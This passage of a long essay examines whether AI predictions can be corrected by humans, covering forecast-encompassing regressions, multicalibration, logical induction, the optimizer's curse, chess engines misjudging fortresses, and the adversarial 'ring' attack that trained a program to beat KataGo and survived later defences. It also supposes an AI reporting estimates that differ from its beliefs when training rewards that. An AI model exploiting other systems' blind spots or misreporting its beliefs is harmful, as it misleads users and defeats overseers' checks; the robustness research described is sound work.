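Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the mean squared error into three parts: one from the average error, one from a slope other than 1, and the scatter that no straight-line correction can remove. They applied this to forecasts of the American economy from 1953 to 1963. One set of forecasts put gross national product at $447 billion on average, against an actual average of $458 billion, and had a typical error of $16.7 billion. The average error and the slope together accounted for about 45% of its mean squared error. Another set had a typical error of only $7.9 billion and almost no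 bias, but the two correctable parts made up 59% of its mean squared error, with 55% coming from its slope of 0.925. A larger share of the error was therefore correctable in the more accurate set.

These figures cover only eleven years, and the fitted line comes from the same data it corrects. As Mincer and Zarnowitz point out, a correction based on past errors will improve future forecasts only if the forecaster and the economy keep behaving the same way.

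*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the test to quarterly surveys of American forecasters from 1968 onwards. Their inflation forecasts failed badly and tended strongly to be too low, while their forecasts of several other variables generally did much better. The same forecasters could therefore be close to efficient in one domain and far from it in another.

Mincer and Zarnowitz called a forecast "efficient" if its slope was 1, which is a much weaker property than epistemic efficiency. The AI in the two-forecaster example would pass their test if the true values varied widely, because nobody could improve its estimates by looking at those estimates alone. To find out whether the human can improve them, the regression has to include her estimate, Z:

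Y = α + βX + γZ + error.

Here γ is a coefficient, unrelated to the tolerance in multicalibration. If the AI is efficient relative to the human, α and γ are 0 and β is 1. If their errors were independent, β would be about 0.8 and γ about 0.2, the weights worked out above. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, β would be about 1.25 and γ about −0.25.

Economists call this an encompassing test. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, treats it as an alternative to testing which forecast has the smaller average loss. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (Dimitriadis and Schnaitmann, 2019) defines one forecast as encompassing another if no weighted sum of the two has a lower expected loss than the first alone, meaning that the best weights are 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

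Some versions of the test check only that γ is 0, which doesn't establish efficiency. Suppose an AI knows everything the human knows but always reports double its best estimate. Then γ is 0 because her estimate adds no information, but β is 0.5, so she can correct the AI by halving its figures.

For yes-or-no events, researchers adapt the regression to probabilities. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) predicts whether the economy is in recession from the log-odds of two competing forecasts, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). It then tests whether the benchmark forecast's coefficient is zero. If the test does not reject zero, the benchmark adds no detectable information to the new forecast, but the new forecast may still be miscalibrated.

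Fair and Shiller used the encompassing regression to compare forecasts of US output between 1976 and 1986 from a survey of professionals and two commercial firms with forecasts from statistical models. For forecasts four quarters ahead, a large economic model contained information missing from the survey and from both firms' forecasts. The professionals could have used the model's forecasts but had overlooked something useful in them. Some caution is warranted because the model was Fair's own, although he and Shiller gave it only data from before each forecast period. They could not tell which of the two firms was better informed because the firms' forecasts were too similar.

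These regressions apply a very small class of the auditors described earlier. The coefficients come out at 0, 1 and 0 exactly when the residual averages zero and is uncorrelated with both X and Z. The regressions can therefore miss patterns that a larger class would catch. Suppose r is 0.25 on half of the questions and 0.75 on the other half. Over all the questions, γ is 0 and the AI appears efficient. But an observer who can tell the two kinds of question apart should move towards the human's figure on one kind and away from it on the other. Similarly, Bates and Granger's weights are optimal only among fixed weights, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) shows how to correct the resulting combination further.

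A predictable error can also go undetected in a short record. If the AI's and the human's errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, γ is 0.2, and about 16 questions are enough to make it twice its standard error, the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. If the AI's standard deviation is 0.1 instead, γ is about 0.0025, and reaching that threshold takes about 1,600 questions. A study with 200 questions would probably find no sign that the human could improve on the AI, even though she could.

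## Whether greater capability removes predictable errors

If a record is too short to reveal a predictable error, it is also too short to rule one out, so people who expect a superintelligence to be efficient tend to argue from its ability instead. The simplest such argument, from the discussion page on Arbital, assumes that an AI will not knowingly be biased and that a superintelligence predicts its own remaining errors better than humans do. If both assumptions hold, humans cannot predict any of its remaining errors, and the superintelligence is efficient at every task.

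### Finding errors and correcting them

Even if superintelligences are by definition better at predicting their own errors, as the reader who proposed the argument thinks, they may still miss errors that others find. Suppose an AI's draft estimates contain 100 biases. The AI finds and removes 90, and a person checking the same drafts would find 30. If her chance of noticing a bias doesn't depend on whether the AI noticed it, she will find about 3 of the 10 that remain. The AI is three times as good as she is at finding its own biases, but it still isn't efficient relative to her.

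Assuming that the AI predicts its residuals at least as well as any person in every recognisable group of cases would repair the argument, but this assumption restates the conclusion. Once the AI has corrected everything it can, its best prediction of its own residual is always zero. A person beats that prediction exactly when she has a correction that lowers the mean squared error, which is what it means for the AI to be inefficient relative to her.

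The premise can also fail simply because the human has information the AI lacks. In the example where the AI and the human have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, suppose she predicts that the truth lies a fifth of the way from the AI's estimate to hers. Her prediction of the AI's residual then has a mean squared error of 0.8, while the AI's own prediction, zero, has a mean squared error of 1. She predicts the residual better, despite being much worse at the original question, because she knows her own estimate and the AI doesn't. A more capable AI might remove this advantage by working out what she would say.

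The other premise, that an AI will not knowingly be biased, is easier to satisfy but supports less than it seems to. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent and who updates them by Bayes' rule, expects to be well calibrated however bad her starting beliefs are. Suppose she is certain that a coin is fair, but it lands heads 80% of the time. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, she still forecasts 50% and expects heads on half of the remaining tosses. She is never knowingly biased, yet anyone who has kept a record of the tosses can correct her. A forecaster who began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely would by now forecast about 80%. The two forecasts differ because the first forecaster ruled out the truth before she started, not because she cares less about accuracy.

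Few arguments need efficiency at every task. The commenter on the Arbital page who made this objection adds that assuming an AI is smarter in every way only makes the safety problem easier. As a first step, he is willing to assume something like epistemic efficiency relative to an average college graduate. The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, but maintains that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is not relevant, because it could not even play superhuman chess. That goes too far, since the Arbital entry allows that a grandmaster with hours to think might improve on a superhuman chess program's move.

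The commenter's version, with a modest observer in place of all humanity, is also closer to what anyone has managed to prove.

### What minimising error guarantees

Błasiok and colleagues give the best formal reason to expect that better predictors make fewer predictable errors. They show that most neural networks with nearly the lowest possible error for their size are multicalibrated against much smaller networks. If a small network could predict a large one's residuals, adding the small network to the large one would lower the error, and the error can fall by a given amount only a limited number of times.

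In more detail, let f be the large network and let a small one, c, be the auditor, with an output between −1 and 1. For a case x with outcome y, define

β = E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))],

so that β is far from zero if the auditor's output tracks the residual. Now add β times the auditor's output to each prediction. Writing L for the mean squared error, the new error is

L(f) − 2β² + β²E[c²] ≤ L(f) − β².

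The inequality holds because c² is never more than 1. Raising any prediction below 0 to 0, and lowering any prediction above 1 to 1, can only reduce the error further.

Suppose that predictions are 0.2 too low on average for a recognisable tenth of the cases. An auditor that returns 1 for those cases and 0 for the rest has a β of 0.02. Adding 0.02 to their predictions lowers the mean squared error by 0.00076, almost twice the guaranteed 0.0004. (Adding the full 0.2 would lower it by 0.004.)

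The corrected predictor is itself a neural network. If f has n nodes (a network's basic computing units) and the auditor has k, the corrected predictor needs n + k + 2, because the cutting off takes two more. So if f was nearly the best network of its size and an auditor can still predict its residuals, slightly larger networks must be able to do noticeably better.

That can't be true at many sizes. The best achievable error never rises as networks grow, and it always lies between 0 and 1. If you look only at sizes spaced k + 2 nodes apart, the best error can fall by more than some amount α between neighbours at most 1/α times. There are k + 2 ways to place the starting point, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes are "unlucky". At every other size, any network whose error is within ε of the best for that size satisfies

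|β| ≤ √(α + ε)

for every auditor with k nodes.

With auditors of 1,000 nodes and α = 0.0001, there are at most about 10 million unlucky sizes, or 1% of the sizes up to a billion nodes. A perfectly optimised network of any other size has a tolerance of 0.01. If training stops with the error 0.0024 above its minimum, the tolerance rises to 0.05, and predictions could be off by 0.5 on average for a group that makes up a tenth of the cases.

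The theorem doesn't require the network's predictions to be close to the truth, which is its main advance on earlier results. It does require that the type of model used can represent the corrected predictor. Logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, can have the lowest error in its class and still be miscalibrated, because the corrected predictor may no longer be a logistic regression.

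Unlucky sizes also exist, at least in a simpler setting. Błasiok and colleagues consider predictors that can use only a limited number of inputs to predict an outcome that depends on a majority vote. With 101 random votes, a predictor that counts 100 of them can determine the result unless they split 50–50, which happens about 8% of the time. When they do, an observer who has seen only the last vote can correct the predictor, even though that vote alone is almost useless for predicting the result.

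The result rests on strong assumptions. The network must come close to the lowest error possible for its size, and Błasiok and colleagues do not show that ordinary training achieves this. They also assume unlimited data and computing power, and measure the error on the same distribution of cases throughout. The result extends beyond squared error to other "proper" losses, for which reporting your true probability is the best policy, including the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train neural networks. They also show that adding a small penalty for the network's size avoids the unlucky sizes. But they knew of no experiments measuring multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

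A bigger difficulty is that people are not small networks given the same inputs. If it took a billion nodes to reproduce one person's judgement, there could be 10 trillion unlucky sizes at the same α, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about any particular network with fewer than 10 trillion nodes. The person may also know things that are not in x.

Removing a predictable bias reduces error, much as trading on a mispriced asset earns a profit, and either gain can be too small to bother with. If predictions are 0.2 too low for one case in a thousand, removing the bias entirely lowers the overall mean squared error by only 0.00004. A developer who wants the lowest error therefore has only a weak reason to correct the bias, even if those few cases matter a great deal to somebody.

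### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a related guarantee without a fixed distribution of cases. It covers questions that a reasoner could answer with more time, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

Each day the reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The probabilities serve as prices, so a share in a statement with a probability of 30% costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders are rules for buying and selling these shares that run in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computing they need grows at a manageable rate over the days. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits, and Garrabrant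 and colleagues found an algorithm that computes one.

The algorithm goes through a list of every efficient trader. It gives each trader a range of budgets and pools all their orders into one fund, with exponentially smaller weights for traders further down the list. On day n it searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The fund's total gain therefore stays below $1. If any trader on the list could win without limit, the fund would too, so no trader can.

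This method uses brute force to let a reasoner predict its own errors as well as its critics do, by simulating all of those critics. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the resulting prices come close to epistemic efficiency. Any efficient rule, including one that depends on the prices, may pick statements from any sequence that the slow process can eventually settle. If the proportion of true statements among those picked converges, the average bias of the prices on them converges to zero.

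The guarantee is very weak at finite times. The hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹ in the fund, and the proof caps that trader's winnings only at 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars (more than 7 × 10³⁰). The actual prices might do far better, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe the convergence bounds as poor and the algorithm as impractical. Their result shows that computable reasoning can in principle become impossible for any efficient observer to correct, but it does not specify the level of capability at which this happens.

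The guarantee also depends on feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π too remote to compute. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each statement a probability of 50%. But if a billion statements in a row are true, her record makes her look far too pessimistic. After the next cluster she may look far too optimistic, even though nobody without the digits could have told her which way to adjust her estimates.

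A forecaster who learned the answer for the first statement in a cluster before her next forecast was due could get the rest of the cluster right. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's average bias converges to zero on any selection of statements for which an efficient method can work out each answer before the next forecast. Without such feedback, they prove only that the average bias keeps returning to zero, so it could be large most of the time.

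### Unfamiliar cases and the wrong target

Suppose a network learns to predict mortgage repayments using data from a decade of rising house prices, and gives one group of borrowers a 95% chance of repaying. House prices then fall, and only 80% of similar borrowers repay. The network may have had the lowest possible error on the decade's loans, because its predictions for a slump didn't count toward that error. A banker who remembers an earlier slump could have said in advance that the forecasts would be too high.

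Including a few slump loans in the training data might not help. If they made up 0.5% of the cases, a network with a tolerance of 0.01 could be completely wrong about all of them and still count as multicalibrated. This objection is weaker against a system with broad knowledge. A superintelligence could read about earlier slumps, notice that prices had started to fall and lower its forecasts, as the banker would.

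Greater ability helps less if the feedback is wrong. Suppose an AI learns to estimate the ages of rocks from a laboratory's published dates, all of which are 5% too old because of a faulty instrument. The better the AI gets at matching those dates, the more exactly it reproduces the error. A geologist who knows about the faulty instrument can correct every estimate. The AI might discover the error by comparing the dates with other evidence, but correcting for it would lower the AI's score as long as training rewards agreement with the laboratory.

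An AI can also fail to apply an available correction because its training rewards something other than accuracy. Suppose it has to estimate a quantity that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and loses 3 points for each unit it guesses too low but only 1 point for each unit too high. Guessing 75 minimizes its expected loss. The true value averages 50, so the guess is 25 too high on average, and an observer who knows the scoring rule can subtract 25. The AI may have correctly calculated that the average is 50. Here greater capability makes the error more predictable, because a more capable AI will arrive at 75 more reliably.

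In cases like this, the AI's internal estimate could be efficient even though its reported estimate is not. The two-premise argument is about what an AI believes. It applies to what the AI tells people only if something rewards the AI for reporting its beliefs.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among unbiased estimates can also produce a predictable error. Suppose ten projects are all worth exactly 0, and an AI estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the AI picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by about 1.5 on average. Anyone who knows how the AI chose can predict that it overestimated the project's value.

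Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), though writers on finance and management had noticed it in the 1970s and 1980s. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize is likely to win it. Smith and Winkler point out that it can affect any attempt to optimise using imperfect estimates.

A planner that considers more options tends to overestimate its chosen option by more. If every project is worthless and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 projects appears to be worth about 3.2 on average, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9. If an AI's ability to search through plans improves faster than its ability to judge them, its errors about the value of its chosen plan will become more predictable.

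This is possible because "unbiased" has two meanings. The AI's estimates are unbiased in that, for any given true value, they average out to that value. Efficiency requires that, for any given estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. When every project is worth 0, an estimate of 1.5 fails this requirement because it should always be corrected to 0.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they describe as disciplined scepticism. Suppose the true values of projects vary around 0 with a standard deviation of s, and the noise in each estimate still has a standard deviation of 1. The expected true value of a project with estimate X is then

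X · s²/(s² + 1).

If s is 1, the AI should halve every estimate. With ten projects, the highest raw estimate averages about 2.2. That project's true value averages about 1.1, as does its corrected estimate. The curse disappears because the corrected estimate already accounts for all the information used to choose the project.

The correction can change which project ranks highest when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose s is 1, and the AI values project A at 3, with noise of standard deviation 2, and project B at 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. After the correction, the estimates are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B.

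The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler published a *Correction* in 2007 because a simulation error had made some of their figures for expected disappointment wrong, but this pattern still held.

An AI needs to know s to apply the correction. If it assumed that s was 1 when all ten projects were worthless, it would still expect to gain about 0.77 from the winner. It can learn something about s from the estimates themselves. If the ten estimates vary no more than they would from noise alone, that suggests the projects hardly differ. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which is based on this idea. With only ten projects, the AI will remain unsure of s, and a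 person who knows that projects of this kind nearly always fail could still correct it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some predictable errors would remain at any level of ability because the forecast itself causes them. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* gives the simplest case. Each day a forecaster announces the probability of snow, and an imagined opponent called Nature makes it snow if and only if the forecast is below 50%. Forecasts below 50% are therefore always too low and the rest are always too high, so anyone who knows this rule and hears the forecast can correct it perfectly.

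Belot credits Oakes and Dawid in 1985 with the underlying result that no forecasting system is calibrated for every possible sequence of events. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) uses a version in which the weather remains partly random. If the forecaster announces a probability x of up to ½, the real chance of rain is x + ½, and if she announces a higher x, the real chance is 1 − x. The real chance therefore never equals the announced one. For example, an announcement of 30% makes the chance 80%, and an announcement of 80% makes it 20%.

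A superintelligence could understand all this and still have no accurate number to announce. It would know that announcing 30% brings snow and announcing 60% prevents it. Its forecast would be knowingly biased, contrary to an assumption of the two-premise argument that an AI's never is.

Belot also shows that every forecasting system fails to be calibrated on "typical" sequences of outcomes, in a topological sense, even though each Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated. Typical sequences in this sense include long stretches in which outcomes go against the forecast day after day, as in the snow example, and there is little reason to expect ordinary weather to behave like that. Belot sees no special problem for a pragmatic statistician. He is arguing against the view that rationality requires certainty of being calibrated.

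*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a suitable randomised method brings a forecaster's announced probabilities and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever sequence Nature picks. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce a 49% or 51% chance of snow, and Nature has to fix the weather before the coin lands. Nature cannot then arrange for snow on the 49% days and sunshine on the 51% days. The proportion of snowy days will be about the same for both announcements, and the forecaster can adjust her numbers to match it as the record grows.

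The method requires no knowledge of the weather, so a forecaster can achieve calibration this way without being informative. It also works only if Nature can't see the result of the coin toss. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual assumption as an opponent who sees everything the forecaster does except her random draws. Belot notes that randomising makes no difference if Nature can respond to the probability announced that day. People who react to a published forecast have already seen that probability, so randomising would not guarantee calibration for an AI whose forecasts move markets or change government policy.

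The snow example relies on an abrupt switch at 50%, but real reactions are often more gradual. Suppose the chance that a river floods a town is 80% when the announced probability is 0%, and falls steadily to 20% as the announced probability rises to 100%, because the town builds higher defences. A forecast of 50% is then accurate. An accurate forecast always exists if the real chance changes continuously with the announced one. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly allow only traders whose orders change continuously with prices, which ensures that suitable prices exist.

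In the flood example, a forecaster who ignored the town's response would announce 80%, and floods would follow only 32% of the time. A more capable forecaster could predict the response and announce 50%.

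## Superhuman game programs with errors people can predict

None of these arguments settles whether any existing system is efficient. Chess and Go programs are a good test, because the best ones are far stronger than any human and give a numerical estimate of who is winning in every position. People can sometimes work out the right answer themselves and compare it with the program's estimate.

Yudkowsky expects chess programs to pass only part of this test. On Arbital he treats them as efficient relative to an ordinary player, but he doesn't assume that every odd-looking move is a good one. His remarks are about moves, and a program's estimates of positions could be less reliable. For example, a program may play a drawn position perfectly well even though it rates the position as winning.

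### Fortresses in chess

A fortress is a chess position in which one side has many more pieces but cannot break through, so the game is a draw if both sides play well. Guid and Bratko report in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (2012) that the leading programs of the time typically scored fortresses as winning.

In one example, every leading program playing White would capture Black's queen with a knight. White then has a queen against a bishop, and the program Rybka put White's advantage at about 6.8 pawns. But Black can lock the pawns together so that White cannot break through. The overestimate led the programs to miss a win, which White could have had by leaving the queen alone and slowly bringing up the king and knight to take a pawn.

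Guid and Bratko found that people can often detect the error from the programs' scores. In a winning position, the score usually rises as the program looks further ahead and finds ways to make progress. In this fortress, Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 whether it looked 2 half-moves ahead or 20. The same thing happened with Rybka and another top program, Houdini, in all twelve fortresses that Guid and Bratko took from grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky's endgame manual. A poor chess player could therefore correct the program by moving her estimate towards a draw whenever the score is high but flat.

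The rule sometimes fails. In another position from the manual, Rybka's scores were flat, but White could win by sacrificing two pawns. When a 2006 version of Rybka looked at least four half-moves ahead, it also gave a score of 4.92 to every winning position with a king and rook against a lone king. These positions are easy for a human to win, but Rybka sometimes failed to do so.

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a more extreme example. White has a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind blocked pawns, and all three bishops move only on dark squares. White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another for the rest of the game. Any other first move loses.

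Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, collected 53 positions, including this one, several fortresses and many variations on them. A program got a position right if its estimate after searching was within 0.25 of the correct value, counting a loss as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. With 20 minutes a move, the chess program Stockfish 15 got 57% right. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, got 45% right after an equivalent search. A version of AlphaZero with less training and a much smaller search got under 4% right. Zahavy and colleagues say that humans can solve most puzzles of this kind, but they did not test anyone on this set.

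In the variations, Stockfish's errors usually favoured the side with more pieces, so a person who could see the blockade could predict their direction. Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had only one bishop, but as winning for Black when Black had two. When Zahavy and colleagues gave White enough extra bishops to have the larger army, Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for White, although it was still a draw. Exceptions included a winning position that Stockfish evaluated as a draw. These evaluations of individual positions come from a web version of Stockfish that was not running at full strength.

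Fortresses also arise in games between top programs. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero, a program that relies on a large neural network, drew against Stockfish by building a fortress in a lost position. Stockfish scored one position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. Monroe and Chalmers' own neural network put the chance of a draw at 76%. Another program can therefore correct this error, as people can, and better programs may eventually stop making it. The results above are for older versions of Stockfish, which has since reached version 19 (*Zugwise*, 2026).

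AlphaZero's chess score is explicitly an estimate of the expected result. The scores from Rybka and Stockfish are arguably only tools for choosing moves, so they may not count as estimates of the result. But in Guid and Bratko's first example, the score also failed as a tool for choosing moves.

### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo refines both by searching through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

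Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It started with random play against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win. When planning a move, it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply, but it had no access to the network's weights.

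Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited a loophole by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

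The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found an error in how KataGo judges positions. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe and passes up chances to save it until it is too late. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

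KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before KataGo lost the ring. The adversary's estimates of who would win were less confident and changed much more slowly.

People can use the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost always beat any opponent. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. The method is simple enough for an amateur to copy, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

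An error like this can make a program's forecasts score very badly. Suppose a program gives itself a 99% chance of winning in positions with such a ring, but loses 90% of the games to people who know the method. Its Brier score is about 0.88. Someone who replaced every 99% with 10% would score 0.09, so nearly all of the error was predictable. That person could be a weak player who should defer to the program in almost every other position.

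KataGo learns to predict who will win when it plays against itself. Its estimate may be right as a prediction of that, since an opponent with the same blind spot might never attack the ring. But a person who asks the program who is winning usually wants to know about the position on the board. On that question, KataGo was not efficient relative to humans, despite its huge average advantage over them.

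### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developer responded by changing its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games it played against itself started from positions with rings on the board, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. A network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, according to the project's website, and in all 50 games with 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against this network, it won 47% of games even when the network used 4,096 visits.

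*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One goal was a program that people cannot lead into game-losing blunders a human would avoid. This property is close to efficiency relative to humans.

They first attacked newer KataGo networks that had trained on more ring positions. Next, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods. They estimated that the new program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

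None of the defences withstood a newly trained adversary:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
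| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't a like-for-like comparison of the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

All the attacks in the table used rings, but the new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to a human and hardly affect how difficult the ring is to defend. But programs that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed on the next. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which the December 2023 network pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but won less often when the network searched more.

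After nine rounds of training, the final program could beat every earlier adversary. A new adversary trained separately won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The 42% in the table came from the last adversary in the series, which used about a quarter as much computing power as the program it attacked.

### How much these errors count against efficiency

A program found the ring attack, using a great deal of computing power. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. In 2021, an unaided person may well have been unable to find flaws in KataGo's estimates, which is the standard Yudkowsky applies to chess engines on Arbital.

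But once these players had learned the pattern, they could recognise it unaided and predict the errors in KataGo's estimates. KataGo therefore lost whatever efficiency it had relative to them, even though the network hadn't changed. Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligence to be efficient relative to all of humanity, including people with computers. And chess players discovered fortresses for themselves.

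The attack depended on the adversary being able to run KataGo's network on any position and play against it for as long as needed. People might not have that kind of access to a superintelligence, and similar errors could then exist without anyone finding them. The superintelligence would then be efficient relative to people partly because they had too few chances to test it.

Another reply is that such positions are rare in ordinary play. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggests that the network has learned a simple rule for counting the empty points next to a group, in which the count is passed from stone to stone. Such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. Tseng and colleagues report a similar theory from KataGo's developer, who thought that convolutional networks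 might be the cause. The vision transformer's failure counts against convolutional networks being the cause.

The flaw survived partly because correcting such a rare mistake hardly lowers the overall error. But efficiency also requires having no predictable errors within groups of cases that people can recognise, and a ring is easy to recognise. An opponent can also make a rare position common. Rings hardly ever mattered in KataGo's games against itself, but they decided nearly every game against the adversary. An error's rarity is more reassuring when nobody chooses the cases, as with estimates of the hydrogen in stars.

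The most promising reply is that developers can train a program to avoid known errors. When Zahavy and colleagues let the weaker version of AlphaZero practise from their 53 positions, without giving it the answers, its success rate rose from under 4% to 96%. It also got 88% of held-back variations right. But when they trained it without the original Penrose position or any of its variations, it got only 12% of those right. Most of what it had learned about judging the kinds of blockade it practised did not carry over to a new kind.

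Training might still succeed if it covered enough kinds of error. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding the attack. In their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences, so faster ways of finding attacks would let developers train a program against many more of them. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could come to require an impractical amount of computing power.

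The defences may already have made the weakness harder for people to exploit. According to the project's website, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network when it used a single visit per move, but beating it when it searches more requires a precision that is difficult for humans to learn. With enough search, a defended program might again be efficient relative to most unaided players, even though another program can still find a way to beat it.

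## Whether human forecasters can still improve on AI forecasts

People learned to correct KataGo even though it was far stronger than any of them. In 2026 the best AI systems for forecasting world events were only roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters, so it should be easier for people to improve on their forecasts. Researchers have tested this by combining human and AI forecasts and checking whether the result is more accurate than the AI alone, and their results differ.

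### A tie on ForecastBench

The claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters comes mainly from a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. The institute compares them with superforecasters, people whose measured record of forecasting world events is among the best.

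Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from platforms where people bet on or forecast events, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgement about one-off events.

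"Parity" here means that a statistical test found no clear difference. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two forecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for the leading system (from Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting equality, but a p-value of 0.14 is also compatible with a modest real difference. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

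The superforecasters answered their questions only once, in 2024, and today's systems answer different ones. The institute must therefore adjust for differences in difficulty, and it warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains that for market questions the adjustment takes the forecaster's squared error on each question and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. A negative average means the forecaster beat the market.

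The superforecasters' median scores −0.0173 on the 57 market questions that have resolved (95% confidence interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi's system scores −0.0220 (−0.0403 to −0.0055). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. The comparison also assumes that beating the market was as hard in 2024 as it is now. The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results were public by early October.

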